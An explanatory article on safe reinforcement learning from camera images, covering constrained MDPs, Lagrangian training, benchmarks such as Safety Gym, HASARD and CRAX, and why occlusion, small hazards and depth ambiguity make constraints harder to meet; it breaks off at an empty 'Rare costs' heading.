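# Vision-based safe reinforcement learning: learning policies that respect constraints from RGB and depth images

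## What is safe reinforcement learning, and what changes when the agent sees only images?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost, a second number that the environment returns at every step to record unsafe events such as collisions. The agent must earn its reward while keeping the total cost within a limit. Researchers developed most methods for agents that receive exact readings of their own motion and of the objects around them. Vision-based safe reinforcement learning keeps the reward, cost and limit but replaces those readings with camera images, sometimes with an added channel that gives the distance to whatever each pixel shows.

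### A robot, a goal and some hazards

The example throughout will be a small wheeled robot, because much of the field's evidence comes from one. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks from OpenAI. In the simplest of them, the robot drives across a flat arena to a goal area. Scattered over the floor are hazards, circles that the robot can drive through but is supposed to avoid. Each time it reaches the goal, a new one appears elsewhere, until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. The simulator shuffles the layout before every episode, so memorising a route doesn't help.

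At each step the robot receives an observation, takes an action (for the car-like version, how hard to drive each of two wheels) and gets back two numbers, a reward and a cost. The reward is a small bonus for moving towards the goal and a large one for arriving. The cost is 1 if the robot is inside a hazard and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here it is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

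An action's consequences can be delayed. A turn now may put the robot inside a hazard thirty steps later, but the immediate cost of the turn doesn't reflect this. Many methods therefore train another network, called a critic, alongside the policy to predict future reward. A safety critic predicts the future cost of taking a given action, so that training can discourage the turn itself as well as the final approach to the hazard.

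The usual mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its possible states, the actions open to the agent, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and the reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so an agent that knows the present state has no use for the past. A CMDP adds a cost function and a cost budget, written *d*. The problem is then to find the policy π that solves

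$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\right]\le d$$

where *r* and *c* are the reward and cost at step *t*, *T* is the length of the episode, and the expectation 𝔼 is an average over the random layouts and the policy's own random choices. Many papers also discount later steps, counting them for less than early ones. Ray and colleagues added them up at face value in their experiments and set *d* to 25, and later work has largely kept that number.

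A separate cost lets the designer limit unsafe behavior directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every step inside a hazard, but that penalty may be too small to deter the agent. OpenAI's release post, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving can be the profitable choice. In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

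Ray and colleagues argue that a designer cannot calculate before training which penalty will produce which level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may not learn anything. They also point out that a fixed penalty does nothing to keep the agent within a limit during training, and that safety requirements tend to saturate. Once the robot spends few enough steps in hazards, reducing the number further brings little benefit. A budget can specify that point directly, which a weighted sum of reward and cost cannot do.

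More recent results support them, at least for agents with state readings. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested a series of methods on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, with a cost budget of 25. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, was run with the cost simply subtracted from the reward. It stayed within budget on seven of the eight tasks at the lowest level, three at the middle level and two at the highest. PPO with an adjustable penalty stayed within budget on seven, eight and eight tasks respectively. But it gave up reward to do so, earning the most among the methods that stayed within budget in only two of the 24 cases.

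These results do not address an older objection. People can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward function, so constraints may only move the difficulty elsewhere. Ray and colleagues replied that agents can also learn costs from human judgements, and conjectured that a learned prohibition such as "do not strike a human" would transfer between tasks better than a learned goal. That may be true, but if the cost function omits some kind of obstacle, the robot will still drive into it without penalty, and the collision will be counted as safe in every result measured by that cost function.

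### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to train under a budget turns the constraint back into a penalty, but one whose weight moves. That weight is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. In place of the constrained problem, the method solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]-\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right]-d\right)$$

To see why this is the same problem, take a policy whose average cost is above the budget. The bracket is positive, so the minimisation over λ can push the whole expression as low as it likes by making λ larger, and no such policy can win the maximisation. For a policy below budget the bracket is negative, the lowest value comes at λ = 0, and only the reward remains. Training never solves either half exactly. It alternates small steps:

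1. Run the current policy for some episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Adjust the multiplier: new multiplier = max(0, old multiplier + step size × (episode cost − budget)).
3. Change the policy a little, in the direction that raises expected reward minus λ times expected cost.
4. Update the critics on the new data, and start again.

Suppose the multiplier is 0.5, the step size is 0.01 and the budget is 25. The robot spends 40 steps of an episode inside hazards, which is 15 over budget, so the multiplier rises by 0.15 to 0.65. The next policy update then subtracts 0.65 from the reward for each unsafe step. The robot becomes more careful and spends only 15 steps of the following episode inside hazards. That is 10 under budget, so the multiplier drops by 0.10 to 0.55. Six more episodes like this would bring it to zero, where the max(0, …) would keep it. Without that floor, the multiplier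 would turn negative and training would reward the robot for entering hazards. In practice, implementations average the cost over a batch before updating the multiplier. In the Safety Gym experiments, a batch for the wheeled robots was 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes.

The rule's weakness is that it reacts late. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) traced this to the multiplier being, in effect, a running sum of past overruns. If the multiplier starts again from 0.5 and the episode costs fall steadily through 40, 35, 30 and 25, it rises to 0.65, 0.75 and 0.80, then stays at 0.80. It is at its peak when the cost reaches the budget, so the cost keeps falling well below the budget and the robot gives up reward for unnecessary caution. The multiplier then falls, again too slowly, and the cost climbs back over the limit. Stooke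 and colleagues saw such swings, or an overshoot that took long to settle, in most of the Safety Gym tasks.

A larger step size shrinks the swings, but beyond a certain point the multiplier jumps between extremes and the reward falls. Their remedy, taken from control theory, adds one term proportional to the current overrun, which acts at once, and another that responds to rising cost, which acts before the budget is exceeded. In their experiments this damped the oscillations while the reward stayed high. The CRAX results are less encouraging, since the version with the extra terms ended within budget in 79% of cases, compared with 96% for the plain Lagrangian. Both findings can be right, because the first concerns violations during training and the second concerns the finished policy.

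The multiplier also depends on the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the best policy stays the same, but the multiplier has to grow ten times as large and takes longer to get there if the step size is unchanged. Settings that work in one task can therefore fail in another just because the rewards are scaled differently.

The Lagrangian method has held up well against more elaborate methods. Across the eighteen constrained tasks of Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues found that PPO with a Lagrange multiplier removed all but 2.6% of the excess cost incurred by unconstrained PPO, but kept only 24% of the reward. Constrained policy optimisation, which recomputes its penalty at every update to hold the constraint throughout training, kept 78% of the reward but left 59% of the excess cost.

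### Three meanings of "safe"

Papers use the word "safe" for requirements that differ considerably in strictness. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe this diversity as a main obstacle to understanding the field systematically. Three meanings matter for the robot among the hazards.

**Within budget on average, after training.** This is the CMDP constraint as written above, applied to the finished policy. It is the most common reading by far, and a lenient one. With a cost of 0 or 1 per step, a budget of 25 in a 1,000-step episode lets the robot spend 25 steps inside hazards, every episode, and still count as safe. (Where the cost is graded the count no longer translates so neatly; some of the CRAX hazards charge more the deeper the agent goes in.)

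An acceptable average cost can also include episodes with very high costs. *Saute RL* (2022) reports costs during training for a car-like robot driving to a goal. With a Lagrange multiplier, the average cost was 16.65, which would meet a budget of 25, but one episode in ten had a cost of 51 or more. The paper's own method, which adds the remaining budget to the agent's observations, reduced the average to 0.22 and the cost of at least 99% of episodes to zero, with a slightly lower task score. Some researchers therefore limit the probability of a high-cost episode, or the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes, instead of the overall average.

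A state-wise constraint requires the cost to stay under a threshold at every step, regardless of the average. For the robot, this means never entering a hazard. Setting the budget to zero expresses this requirement, because costs are never negative and can average zero only if each one is zero. But a zero budget makes training harder. The episode cost can never fall below the budget, so the multiplier can rise but not fall, and high costs early in training leave a penalty that later training cannot reduce. Methods built for state-wise constraints mostly use other mechanisms, such as a safety filter that checks each proposed action and replaces those it predicts to be unsafe.

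A policy that ends up safe can still damage many robots during training. Stooke and colleagues therefore apply the safety constraint to every intermediate policy. Ray and colleagues proposed a simpler measure, the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. A budget of 25 per 1,000 steps corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025. They trained their wheeled robots for ten million steps, so a run that just met this standard would include 250,000 steps inside hazards. They acknowledged that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

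The third reading probably gets less attention because those 250,000 steps harm nobody in simulation. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes that many benchmark studies compare methods only by the reward and cost of the final policy. The headline results in CRAX also cover only the final policy, which counts as safe if its cost, averaged over 128 test episodes after training, is below 25. CRAX reports violations during training in an appendix, but anyone who wants to train on a physical machine needs that figure too.

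### What an image contains

So far the robot has had a state vector, a short list of numbers describing its motion and surroundings. In Safety Gym, this list includes readings for acceleration, rotation and speed, and for a simulated version of lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. The simulated lidar provides more information than real lidar. By default, the program computes its readings by going through the objects in the arena, and each lidar sensor responds to only one kind of object. The readings can therefore show that a hazard is close by, ahead and to the left, without the robot having to recognise it.

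An RGB frame is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for the strengths of red, green and blue. A 64 × 64 frame, the size used in CRAX, contains 12,288 numbers. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a benchmark built on the video game *Doom*, uses frames of 160 × 120 pixels, or 57,600 numbers, each between 0 and 255. None of these numbers identifies a hazard or gives a distance. The network has to learn that a certain patch of blue is a place to avoid, and to use the patch's size and position in the frame to judge how far away it is. It learns both from the same reward and cost signals that teach it to drive, unless the designer adds another source of training.

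A depth map has one number per pixel, the distance from the camera to the surface visible there. Adding it to a colour image makes an RGB-D image, with four numbers per pixel. Depth gives the network distances it would otherwise have to infer from the colour image, but it leaves out everything that depends on appearance. A pillar stands out clearly in a depth map. The flat circles that mark Safety Gym's hazards would hardly show because they are level with the floor around them, so a robot with depth alone could barely detect the areas it has to avoid.

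The camera's position also matters. An egocentric camera is mounted on the robot and turns with it, as on most real machines. An allocentric camera is placed outside the robot, perhaps above and behind it. It can show objects on all sides of the robot, but the robot takes up only a small part of the image, which is already small.

### Why the robot needs a memory

With an egocentric camera, the robot no longer observes the full state of its surroundings, only what is in front of it. In *HASARD*, the camera covers 90 degrees horizontally, and objects within that view hide other objects. A single frame also doesn't show motion, so a robot rolling towards a hazard and one backing away from it can produce the same image. This problem is called partial observability, because the observation doesn't determine which of several states the agent is in.

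The corresponding model is the constrained partially observable Markov decision process (CPOMDP). It has the states, actions, transition probabilities, reward, costs and budget of a CMDP, plus a set of possible observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent receives only the observation, but the reward and the cost still depend on the true state. This is the main difficulty, because a hazard under the rear wheels incurs the same cost whether or not the camera shows it.

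In a CMDP the present state is all that a policy needs. In a CPOMDP the present image is not, and the best policy, as Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, set out, is a function of the whole history of observations and actions:

$$a_t \sim \pi\left(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t,\ a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}\right)$$

A hypothetical example shows how remembering earlier images can help a policy. The goal is to the robot's right, but the robot has just swung left, so the ground on the right is out of the frame. That ground contains a hazard in half of all episodes and is clear in the other half, and the current image is identical in both cases. Driving across the hazard takes 50 steps, each with a cost of 1. A policy that reads only the current image can't tell the two cases apart. If it always turns right, its average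 cost is 25, which satisfies the usual budget even though half of the episodes contain 50 unsafe steps. If it always takes the long way round, it incurs no cost but wastes time when the ground is clear. Choosing at random gives a result between these two. A policy that still has the frame from before the turn can go right when the ground is clear and take the long way round when it isn't, so it incurs no cost and uses the shorter route half the time.

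In one Safety Gym task, the robot has to push a box to the goal, and the box blocks its camera as it pushes. Hogewind and colleagues found that their agent stayed within the safety limit on this task but made little progress in reward. An earlier image-based method, LAMBDA, did no better, while agents with sensor readings got far more reward. Hogewind and colleagues attributed the gap to the blocked view. The comparison fits that explanation but doesn't fully isolate it, because the simulated lidar is never obstructed and also sorts objects by kind. Either advantage could explain some of the gap. Both image-based agents also had a learned memory, but this was evidently not enough when the useful frames were so far back.

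No practical policy can take in every past frame, so designers compress the history. The simplest option is to feed the network the last few frames together, which reveals motion but leaves out anything older. A recurrent network keeps a summary of the past and updates it with each new image. A more ambitious version trains that summary to be good at prediction. The result is usually called a latent state, a compact learned description of past images and actions that stands in for the true state the agent cannot observe.

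The main division among the methods is whether they learn to predict the environment. Model-free methods do not; they learn a policy and critics from what happened to the agent. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier is the standard example. Ray and colleagues pointed out that model-free methods that store no past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. A world model is a learned model that predicts future latent states, rewards and costs for a given sequence of actions. If it is reasonably accurate, the agent can use the predicted cost of entering a hazard to change its policy without entering the hazard. The agent still needs some real experience of hazards to train the model, and errors in the model cause errors in the predicted cost.

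LAMBDA, for example, draws several versions of its world model, simulates trajectories in each, and trains on the highest predicted cost and the highest predicted reward, so that uncertainty about the model counts against risky actions. Hogewind and colleagues' own method, Safe SLAC, falls between the two approaches because it learns a predictive model but uses it only to provide a latent state for its policy and critics. It is hard to tell from the newest benchmark, CRAX, how much training on simulated trajectories helps, because Tomilin and colleagues tested no model-based methods in it and list that as future work.

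## Why train from camera images instead of state readings?

A policy trained on state readings can only run on a robot that has those readings. In the standard benchmarks, the readings that describe goals and hazards come from the simulator's record of where it placed them. A physical robot has no such record and has to get this information from its sensors. Its designer can feed camera images straight to the policy, or use a separate program to estimate positions from the images and give those to the policy. Many of the arguments for training from images are reasons to use a camera, which both designs do, so they don't help in choosing between the two.

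### What the state vector contains

In Safety Gym's state vector, the readings of the robot's own motion are realistic. The vector also includes a magnetic heading and, for a robot with joints, the joints' positions and speeds, as shown in *engine.py*, the file that builds the tasks. Real robots carry similar but noisier sensors.

The rest of the vector describes the surroundings. Here the program imitates the output of a sensor without simulating how one works. It reads each object's exact coordinates from the physics simulator and converts them into compass and lidar readings. The compass is an arrow of length one that points from the robot to the goal:

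$$u=\frac{R^{\top}\,(p_{\text{goal}}-p_{\text{robot}})}{\lVert p_{\text{goal}}-p_{\text{robot}}\rVert}$$

The *p* terms are the true positions, and *R* is the robot's orientation, which is used to express the arrow relative to the direction the robot faces. A goal straight ahead gives (1, 0) and a goal directly behind gives (−1, 0), regardless of any obstacles in between.

Each kind of object has its own simulated lidar, a ring of equal bins around the robot. The documentation of OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, explains how to read a bin in OmniSafe's *Safety Gymnasium Environment*. An empty bin reads zero. Otherwise the reading depends on *D*, the distance to the nearest object of that kind in that direction, and on the sensor's range:

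$$\ell_i = 1-\frac{D_i}{D_{\max}}$$

A nearby object therefore gives a reading close to 1. (The *Objects* page in the documentation for Safety-Gymnasium, Safety Gym's 2023 successor, gives the formula as distance divided by range. This looks like a mistake, since an object touching the robot would then produce the same reading as an empty bin.) If the designer sets no range, Safety Gym uses a reading that decays exponentially with distance.

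For its goal task, Safety-Gymnasium lists 16 bins and a range of 3 metres. Suppose a hazard's centre is 1.2 metres from the wheeled robot, 50 degrees to the left of straight ahead. Each bin covers 22.5 degrees, so the hazard falls in the third one, which reads 1 − 1.2/3 = 0.6. A second hazard farther away in the same direction wouldn't change the reading, because only the nearest counts. If the goal is 2.7 metres away, one bin in the goal's ring reads 0.1. The other readings are zero, apart from a share that spills into neighbouring bins. Together, the 32 readings give the robot the direction, distance and kind of everything relevant to its next move.

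These readings also give the cost almost directly. The default hazard in Safety Gym has a radius of 0.3 metres, so with a lidar range of 3 metres, the robot is inside a hazard exactly when one of the hazard readings is above 0.9, a rule that a network can learn easily. Ray and colleagues designed the inputs to be easy to learn from. They tried to keep the values between −1 and 1 and to make small changes in the state produce small changes in the observation. They preferred the computed lidar to one that traces rays through the scene because the computed version was better behaved for some kinds of object.

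### What a real robot can measure

A real lidar measures the distance to the first surface each laser pulse hits, but it doesn't identify whether that surface belongs to a vase, a pillar or a person. A laser that scans horizontally from more than three centimetres above the floor would also pass over Safety Gym's flat hazards. On a real floor, the equivalent might be a wet patch or a painted line.

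Safety Gym offers ray-traced lidar as an option, which makes tasks significantly harder according to the Safety-Gymnasium documentation. Even with this option, the simulator supplies the object labels. The rays for each kind of object ignore most other kinds, so a ray that detects hazards passes through a pillar.

A compass that points to the goal is more realistic in some settings. A delivery robot can calculate which way to go if it has a map, its destination's coordinates and a good estimate of its own location. But it has no coordinates for the obstacles it must avoid, such as a dropped box or a pedestrian.

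The benchmark designers see the readings more favourably. In their documentation, Safety-Gymnasium's developers say they consider lidar closer to what real robots observe than a full map would be, because it gives only local information. In *CRAX*, Tomilin and colleagues likewise write that their navigating robots perceive objects through lidar and compass "rather than through privileged positions". Privileged information is exact simulator data that is available in training but not to the deployed agent. Although these robots never see the coordinates themselves, their readings are still privileged if the program computes them from exact coordinates and sorts them by object type, because a deployed robot has no sensor that produces such readings.

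### The case for images

The practical reason to train from images is that cameras are cheap and many robots, cars and drones already have them. A method that needs only a camera can run on these machines without new hardware. This reason is modest on its own, because someone buying a robot that costs as much as a car can also afford a lidar.

A stronger argument is that images show what an object is as well as where it is. Distance readings without labels could not distinguish two objects of the same size at the same distance, even though their costs can be very different. In one task from *HASARD*, the agent has to collect items that restore its health and avoid poisonous ones. In another, it has to fire at hostile units without hitting neutral ones.

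State readings have labels only for the kinds of object that the designer listed. If someone adds a new kind of obstacle to the arena without giving it a lidar ring, the existing readings don't change and the robot can't detect it. A camera image would show the obstacle, but the policy might still not avoid it, because it learned to avoid only things that incurred a cost in training.

Training from images also gives the policy the kind of input it will have when deployed. A policy that has learned to rely on exact distances to every hazard may fail when those distances become uncertain or unavailable. One trained from camera images has already had to deal with hidden objects and judge distances from appearance. *HASARD* (Tomilin et al.) makes a similar argument, naming self-driving cars, assistive robots, drones and industrial automation as applications in which visual perception directly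 affects safety.

Simulated images only loosely match real ones, though. Tomilin and colleagues acknowledge that their *Doom* levels lack visual fidelity and accurate physics. Safety Gym gives each kind of object its own colour, and hazards are translucent blue. A policy that has learned to avoid these blue discs can take camera images from a warehouse as input, but it has never had to recognise the objects found there.

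The argument is most convincing when training takes place on the physical robot, where there is no simulator to read positions from and the policy can use only what the robot's sensors supply. The designer still has to measure the cost, perhaps with a contact sensor on the bumper. Ray and colleagues expected more training on physical robots because they thought useful simulators would be hard to build for complex systems and for tasks involving people.

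### The alternative: estimate positions first

A system can rely on camera images without the policy itself processing them. An object detector, a network trained to find and label objects in a picture, can estimate where the hazards are, and a constrained policy can act on those estimates. The system still needs only a camera and still uses appearance to tell objects apart. The designer can also train the policy on the detector's output, errors included, so that it gets the same kind of input in training and in use.

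Using a separate detector to estimate positions for the policy makes failures easier to diagnose. Engineers can compare the estimated positions with measured ones to find how often the detector misses a hazard, and at what distances. After a collision, they can check the log to see whether the detector missed the object or the policy drove into it despite the detection. A policy that maps pixels directly to wheel commands produces no position estimates to check, although researchers can try to extract them from its internal activity.

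Estimated positions also make formal methods possible, meaning mathematical proofs that a system obeys a rule in every situation the model covers. Suppose the robot moves at speed *v*, can brake at a rate *b*, and has a detector whose distance estimates are never wrong by more than *ε*. A safety check could let it drive on only if

$$\hat d-\varepsilon>\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

where the left side is the smallest distance to the hazard that is consistent with the estimate, and the right side is the distance needed to stop. At 1 metre per second, with braking of 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 0.25 metres. If the detector can be wrong by 0.1 metres, the robot has to brake once the estimate falls to 0.35. (A real check would also allow for reaction time.) The guarantee holds whatever the policy network proposes, because the check can override it. Nobody could write a comparable rule directly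 for 12,288 pixel values, since no formula defines which of those images show a hazard within stopping distance.

The weak point is the assumption about *ε*. If the detector misses the nearest hazard, the check uses the next one, perhaps two metres away, and approves the action. The robot then drives into the missed hazard, even though the check's calculation is correct and its log shows no violation. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) enforces formal constraints on positions from a pretrained detector. Its constraints allow for one type of noise common in object detection, but the paper describes absolute safety with untrusted perception as "epistemologically challenging".

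Training the detector separately from the policy also prevents the cost signal from improving the robot's vision. A detector usually learns from labelled images, and its training loss may penalize a missed hazard on the far side of the arena about as much as one just ahead of the wheels. When a single network maps images to actions, the cost signal can also adjust the layers that process the image, so errors that lead to collisions can count for more. A separate detector also passes on only what it was built to report. If its output is a list of positions, the policy can't respond to an ambiguous part of the image by slowing down.

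A policy trained from pixels can still make perception errors, and they are harder to find because they happen inside the policy. Separate perception seems better for a robot that has to avoid a few known kinds of object and whose designers can measure how often the detector fails. Training from images is better when the danger depends on details that nobody has listed in advance, or when labelled pictures are scarce. In *CRAX*'s tests, every method earned more reward from state vectors than from images, but this is only indirect evidence on the choice because those vectors were exact, unlike a detector's estimates.

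A designer can also combine the two. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, the safety constraints use the object positions from the detector, while the policy can use the whole image to pursue reward. A detection error can still cause a collision, but the policy is no longer restricted to the objects the detector lists.

### How far the field has moved

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019 with state readings as the standard input. It included a camera that produced 60 × 40 pixel images, but this was off by default. By 2022 the image-based methods LAMBDA and Safe SLAC were training on Safety Gym tasks, and in 2023 Safety-Gymnasium added a suite of tasks intended for vision. *HASARD* (2025) describes itself as the first safe reinforcement-learning benchmark devoted entirely to learning from an egocentric camera. In 2026, *CRAX* offered a choice of state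 vectors, egocentric images or allocentric images in every task. Driving simulators such as CARLA (2017) had offered camera images earlier, but the CARLA safety studies that *HASARD* cites put collision penalties in the reward.

State readings remain common inputs. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) compares its image-capable method with eight earlier ones and lists only three of them as accepting images: LAMBDA, Safe SLAC and DreamerV3. Only the first two are safe reinforcement-learning methods, since DreamerV3 is a general method with no mechanism for keeping within a cost budget. The count reflects how researchers had used the methods up to then more than what the methods can do. For example, the table marks PPO with a Lagrange multiplier as not accepting images, but *CRAX* runs it on images with a suitable network.

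Even tasks designed for vision keep the state readings available. Safety-Gymnasium's vision suite includes a driving task called Race, and the documented observation for its first constrained level consists of 32 lidar values, half for the goal and half for the hazards. *CRAX* also uses the state vector by default. Its simplest robot receives 62 numbers, about one two-hundredth as many as a 64 × 64 colour image contains. The main comparison of eight algorithms uses only state vectors, though Tomilin and colleagues trained four of the eight from images in a separate experiment.

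## What makes constraints harder to satisfy from pixels?

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from CRAX. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO, which ignores the cost, and three constrained methods (PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, P3O and FOCOPS) on both state vectors and images. The image-based agents received a single 64 × 64 colour frame at each step, from either an egocentric or an allocentric camera. Each run lasted 500 million steps with a cost budget of 25 per episode, and the team repeated it with ten random seeds.

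Three tasks gave usable results, all at the lowest difficulty level. In Point Goal, a small rolling robot drives to goals among hazards. In Point Push, it pushes a block to the goal, and in Point Circle, it circles a fixed point without crossing a boundary. On all three, every method earned less reward from egocentric images than from state vectors, and even less from allocentric images. No method learned to push the block from the allocentric view. With images, the constrained methods also stayed within the budget less reliably, especially from the allocentric view, and results varied more across seeds.

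On the other five tasks, no method learned a useful policy from images, not even PPO with no constraint, so the constraint can't be the cause. Four of these tasks involve walking robots and the fifth a jointed arm. Their state vectors include joint positions and speeds, but the image-based agents got only the frame. One of the tasks sets a speed limit, and a single frame doesn't show speed.

The comparison also leaves out world-model methods, and its agents saw one frame at a time, with no memory of earlier ones. The image-based agents had differently shaped policy networks. With state vectors, limiting each update to a smaller change in the policy raised the Point Push reward of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier from 25 to 81. Part of the gap between images and state vectors could therefore come from training settings that suit one better than the other.

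Poor visual information should reduce a policy's reward, but it isn't obvious that it should also cause violations. The Lagrange multiplier responds to the measured cost, which doesn't depend on what the robot can see. A robot that can't see the hazards in Point Goal could stay within the cost limit by hardly moving, and a rising penalty should eventually push it towards doing so. A final policy that exceeds the limit therefore suggests that something also went wrong in training. The constrained methods already had little margin with state vectors, where their average costs were between 24.9 and 25.2 in Point Goal and between 25.3 and 32.5 in Point Circle, so even a small extra error could put them over the limit.

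### Hazards out of view

The standard example is PointPush1, the Safety Gym task in which a box blocks the robot's camera. Safe SLAC satisfied the safety constraint there but barely improved its reward, which Hogewind and colleagues attribute to the blocked view.

In *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023) got a similar result with another image-based method. They hypothesize a slightly different cause, that the agent's learned model of the environment is inaccurate because the box hides so much. If so, a longer memory might not help much, because the agent would still interpret what it remembered with a poor model.

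Both papers compare these agents with the same three model-free algorithms, which earned much more reward in PointPush1. Zhan and colleagues write that these algorithms used images, whereas Hogewind and colleagues describe them as using sensor readings. If the algorithms had images, the blocked camera can't explain why they did better, and the learned models are the more likely cause. If they had sensor readings, a blocked camera would be expected to produce this gap.

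CRAX provides some evidence that the blocked view isn't the full explanation. In Point Push, its agents earned more reward with an egocentric camera than with one outside the robot, even though the block can't fill the outside camera's view in the same way. The comparison with Safe SLAC is limited, because the two benchmarks differ in layout and CRAX's agents trained for 500 times as many steps. Still, if hidden hazards were the main problem, the outside camera should have helped, but it made both reward and safety worse. The robot and the hazards also look smaller from outside, and the policy has to locate the robot in the image before it can tell which way to steer.

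Zhan and colleagues call safety violations unavoidable for an agent with a single front camera in an unknown environment. This is convincing for training from scratch, because the robot can't know that blue discs are hazards until it has entered one. The claim is less convincing for a trained policy, because if the hazards stay still, the robot can keep to ground it has recently seen, although this requires memory and probably lowers reward.

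Safe SLAC's low cost in PointPush1 may also be weak evidence that it avoids hazards well, since a robot that makes little progress has fewer chances to enter one. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, found this problem in a simulated car race. The policies with lower costs had mostly driven shorter distances, and none of the policies completed one stage of the track.

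### Hazards that fill only a few pixels

The size of an object in an image follows from similar triangles. If an object has width *W* and is at distance *Z* in front of the camera, its width in pixels is

$$w=\frac{fW}{Z},\qquad f=\frac{64/2}{\tan 45^\circ}=32$$

where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels, here for a 90-degree view across 64 pixels. An upright obstacle 0.4 metres wide and 0.2 metres tall, 3 metres away, is therefore about 4.3 pixels wide and 2.1 pixels tall. It covers about 9 of the 4,096 pixels, or 0.2% of the image. At 1 metre it would cover about 82.

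Safety Gym's flat hazards are even harder to see. Suppose the camera is 0.2 metres above the floor and points straight ahead. A disc with a radius of 0.3 metres, centred 3 metres away, would then be 6.4 pixels wide but less than half a pixel tall, so it would only slightly tint a few pixels.

Small hazards cause a particular problem for methods that learn a latent state by reconstructing images. An encoder compresses the frame into a short list of numbers, a decoder tries to redraw the frame from them, and training reduces the difference between the two:

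$$L=\sum_{i}\left(o_i-\hat{o}_i\right)^2$$

where *o* is the true value of pixel *i* and *ô* is the redrawn value. Suppose the 9-pixel obstacle differs from the floor by half of the full brightness range. Leaving it out adds 9 × 0.5² = 2.25 to the loss. Getting every other pixel wrong by about 6 brightness levels out of 255 adds just as much. Training therefore gives the model as much reason to fix a barely visible error in the floor as to include the obstacle.

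*Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) points out that when all pixels count equally, a model is barely penalized for ignoring a small but important part of the scene. *TaskSense* (2026) reports that performance drops substantially when the relevant objects take up little of the image, so it filters the input before the encoder. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) instead gives more weight to pixels that affect the controller's action.

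The best experimental support comes from *R2-Dreamer* (2026), a world model that doesn't reconstruct images. It did much better than its baselines on five tasks designed around small but critical objects. But these tasks measure reward, so they don't show how often a model that overlooks a small hazard would exceed a cost budget.

Safe methods also have some protection because they usually train the latent state to predict the cost as well as the image. Safe SLAC's results suggest that the balance between the two matters. Its image loss assumes random noise in each pixel, and assuming more noise gives pixel errors less weight relative to errors in predicted cost. Hogewind and colleagues got better results with an unusually high noise level. They attribute this to the large changes between consecutive images in their tasks, but the greater relative weight on the cost could also have helped.

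Reconstruction can't explain the CRAX results, since the four methods there trained their encoders without reconstructing images. Low resolution could still have hurt their performance, because an encoder can't recover an object that is indistinguishable from the floor in the image.

### Distance from a single image

The same formula shows why a single image doesn't determine an obstacle's distance. An obstacle 0.4 metres wide at 3 metres and one 0.8 metres wide at 6 metres are both 4.3 pixels wide in the image. If their shapes and colours match, they look the same, yet the robot has twice as far to go before it hits the larger one.

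Other cues can help. If every hazard has the same size, as Safety Gym's default hazards do, the network can learn to convert apparent size into distance. CRAX's navigation tasks contain hazards of various sizes, so this works less well there. On a level floor, the point where an object touches the ground provides another cue. For a camera at height *h* that points straight ahead, a point on the floor *y* pixels below the horizon is at a distance of

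$$Z=\frac{fh}{y}$$

With the camera at a height of 0.2 metres, a point on the ground 1 metre away appears 6.4 pixels below the horizon, and a point 2 metres away appears 3.2 pixels below it.

Tomilin and colleagues may have weakened this cue by randomly shifting each training frame by up to 4 pixels, a common technique that makes a policy less sensitive to exact positions in the image. With the camera in this example, a 4-pixel vertical shift is larger than the difference in image position between 1 and 2 metres. They used the technique in all their image-based runs, so its effect on the costs is unknown.

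Movement also resolves the ambiguity. If the robot drives half a metre forward, the smaller obstacle grows from 4.3 to 5.1 pixels, while the larger one grows only to about 4.7. A policy that receives two frames and knows how far it has moved can tell them apart, but CRAX's agents received only one frame.

A one-pixel error in an obstacle's measured width causes a larger error in estimated distance when the obstacle is farther away. For the 0.4-metre obstacle, it changes the estimate by well over half a metre at 3 metres but by less than 0.1 metres at 1 metre. This probably matters less for a slow robot, which can wait for a better estimate as it approaches, than for a fast vehicle, which may have to brake before it has one. The share of violations caused by this effect is uncertain, because no experiment described here varied distance information alone.

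### Rare costs

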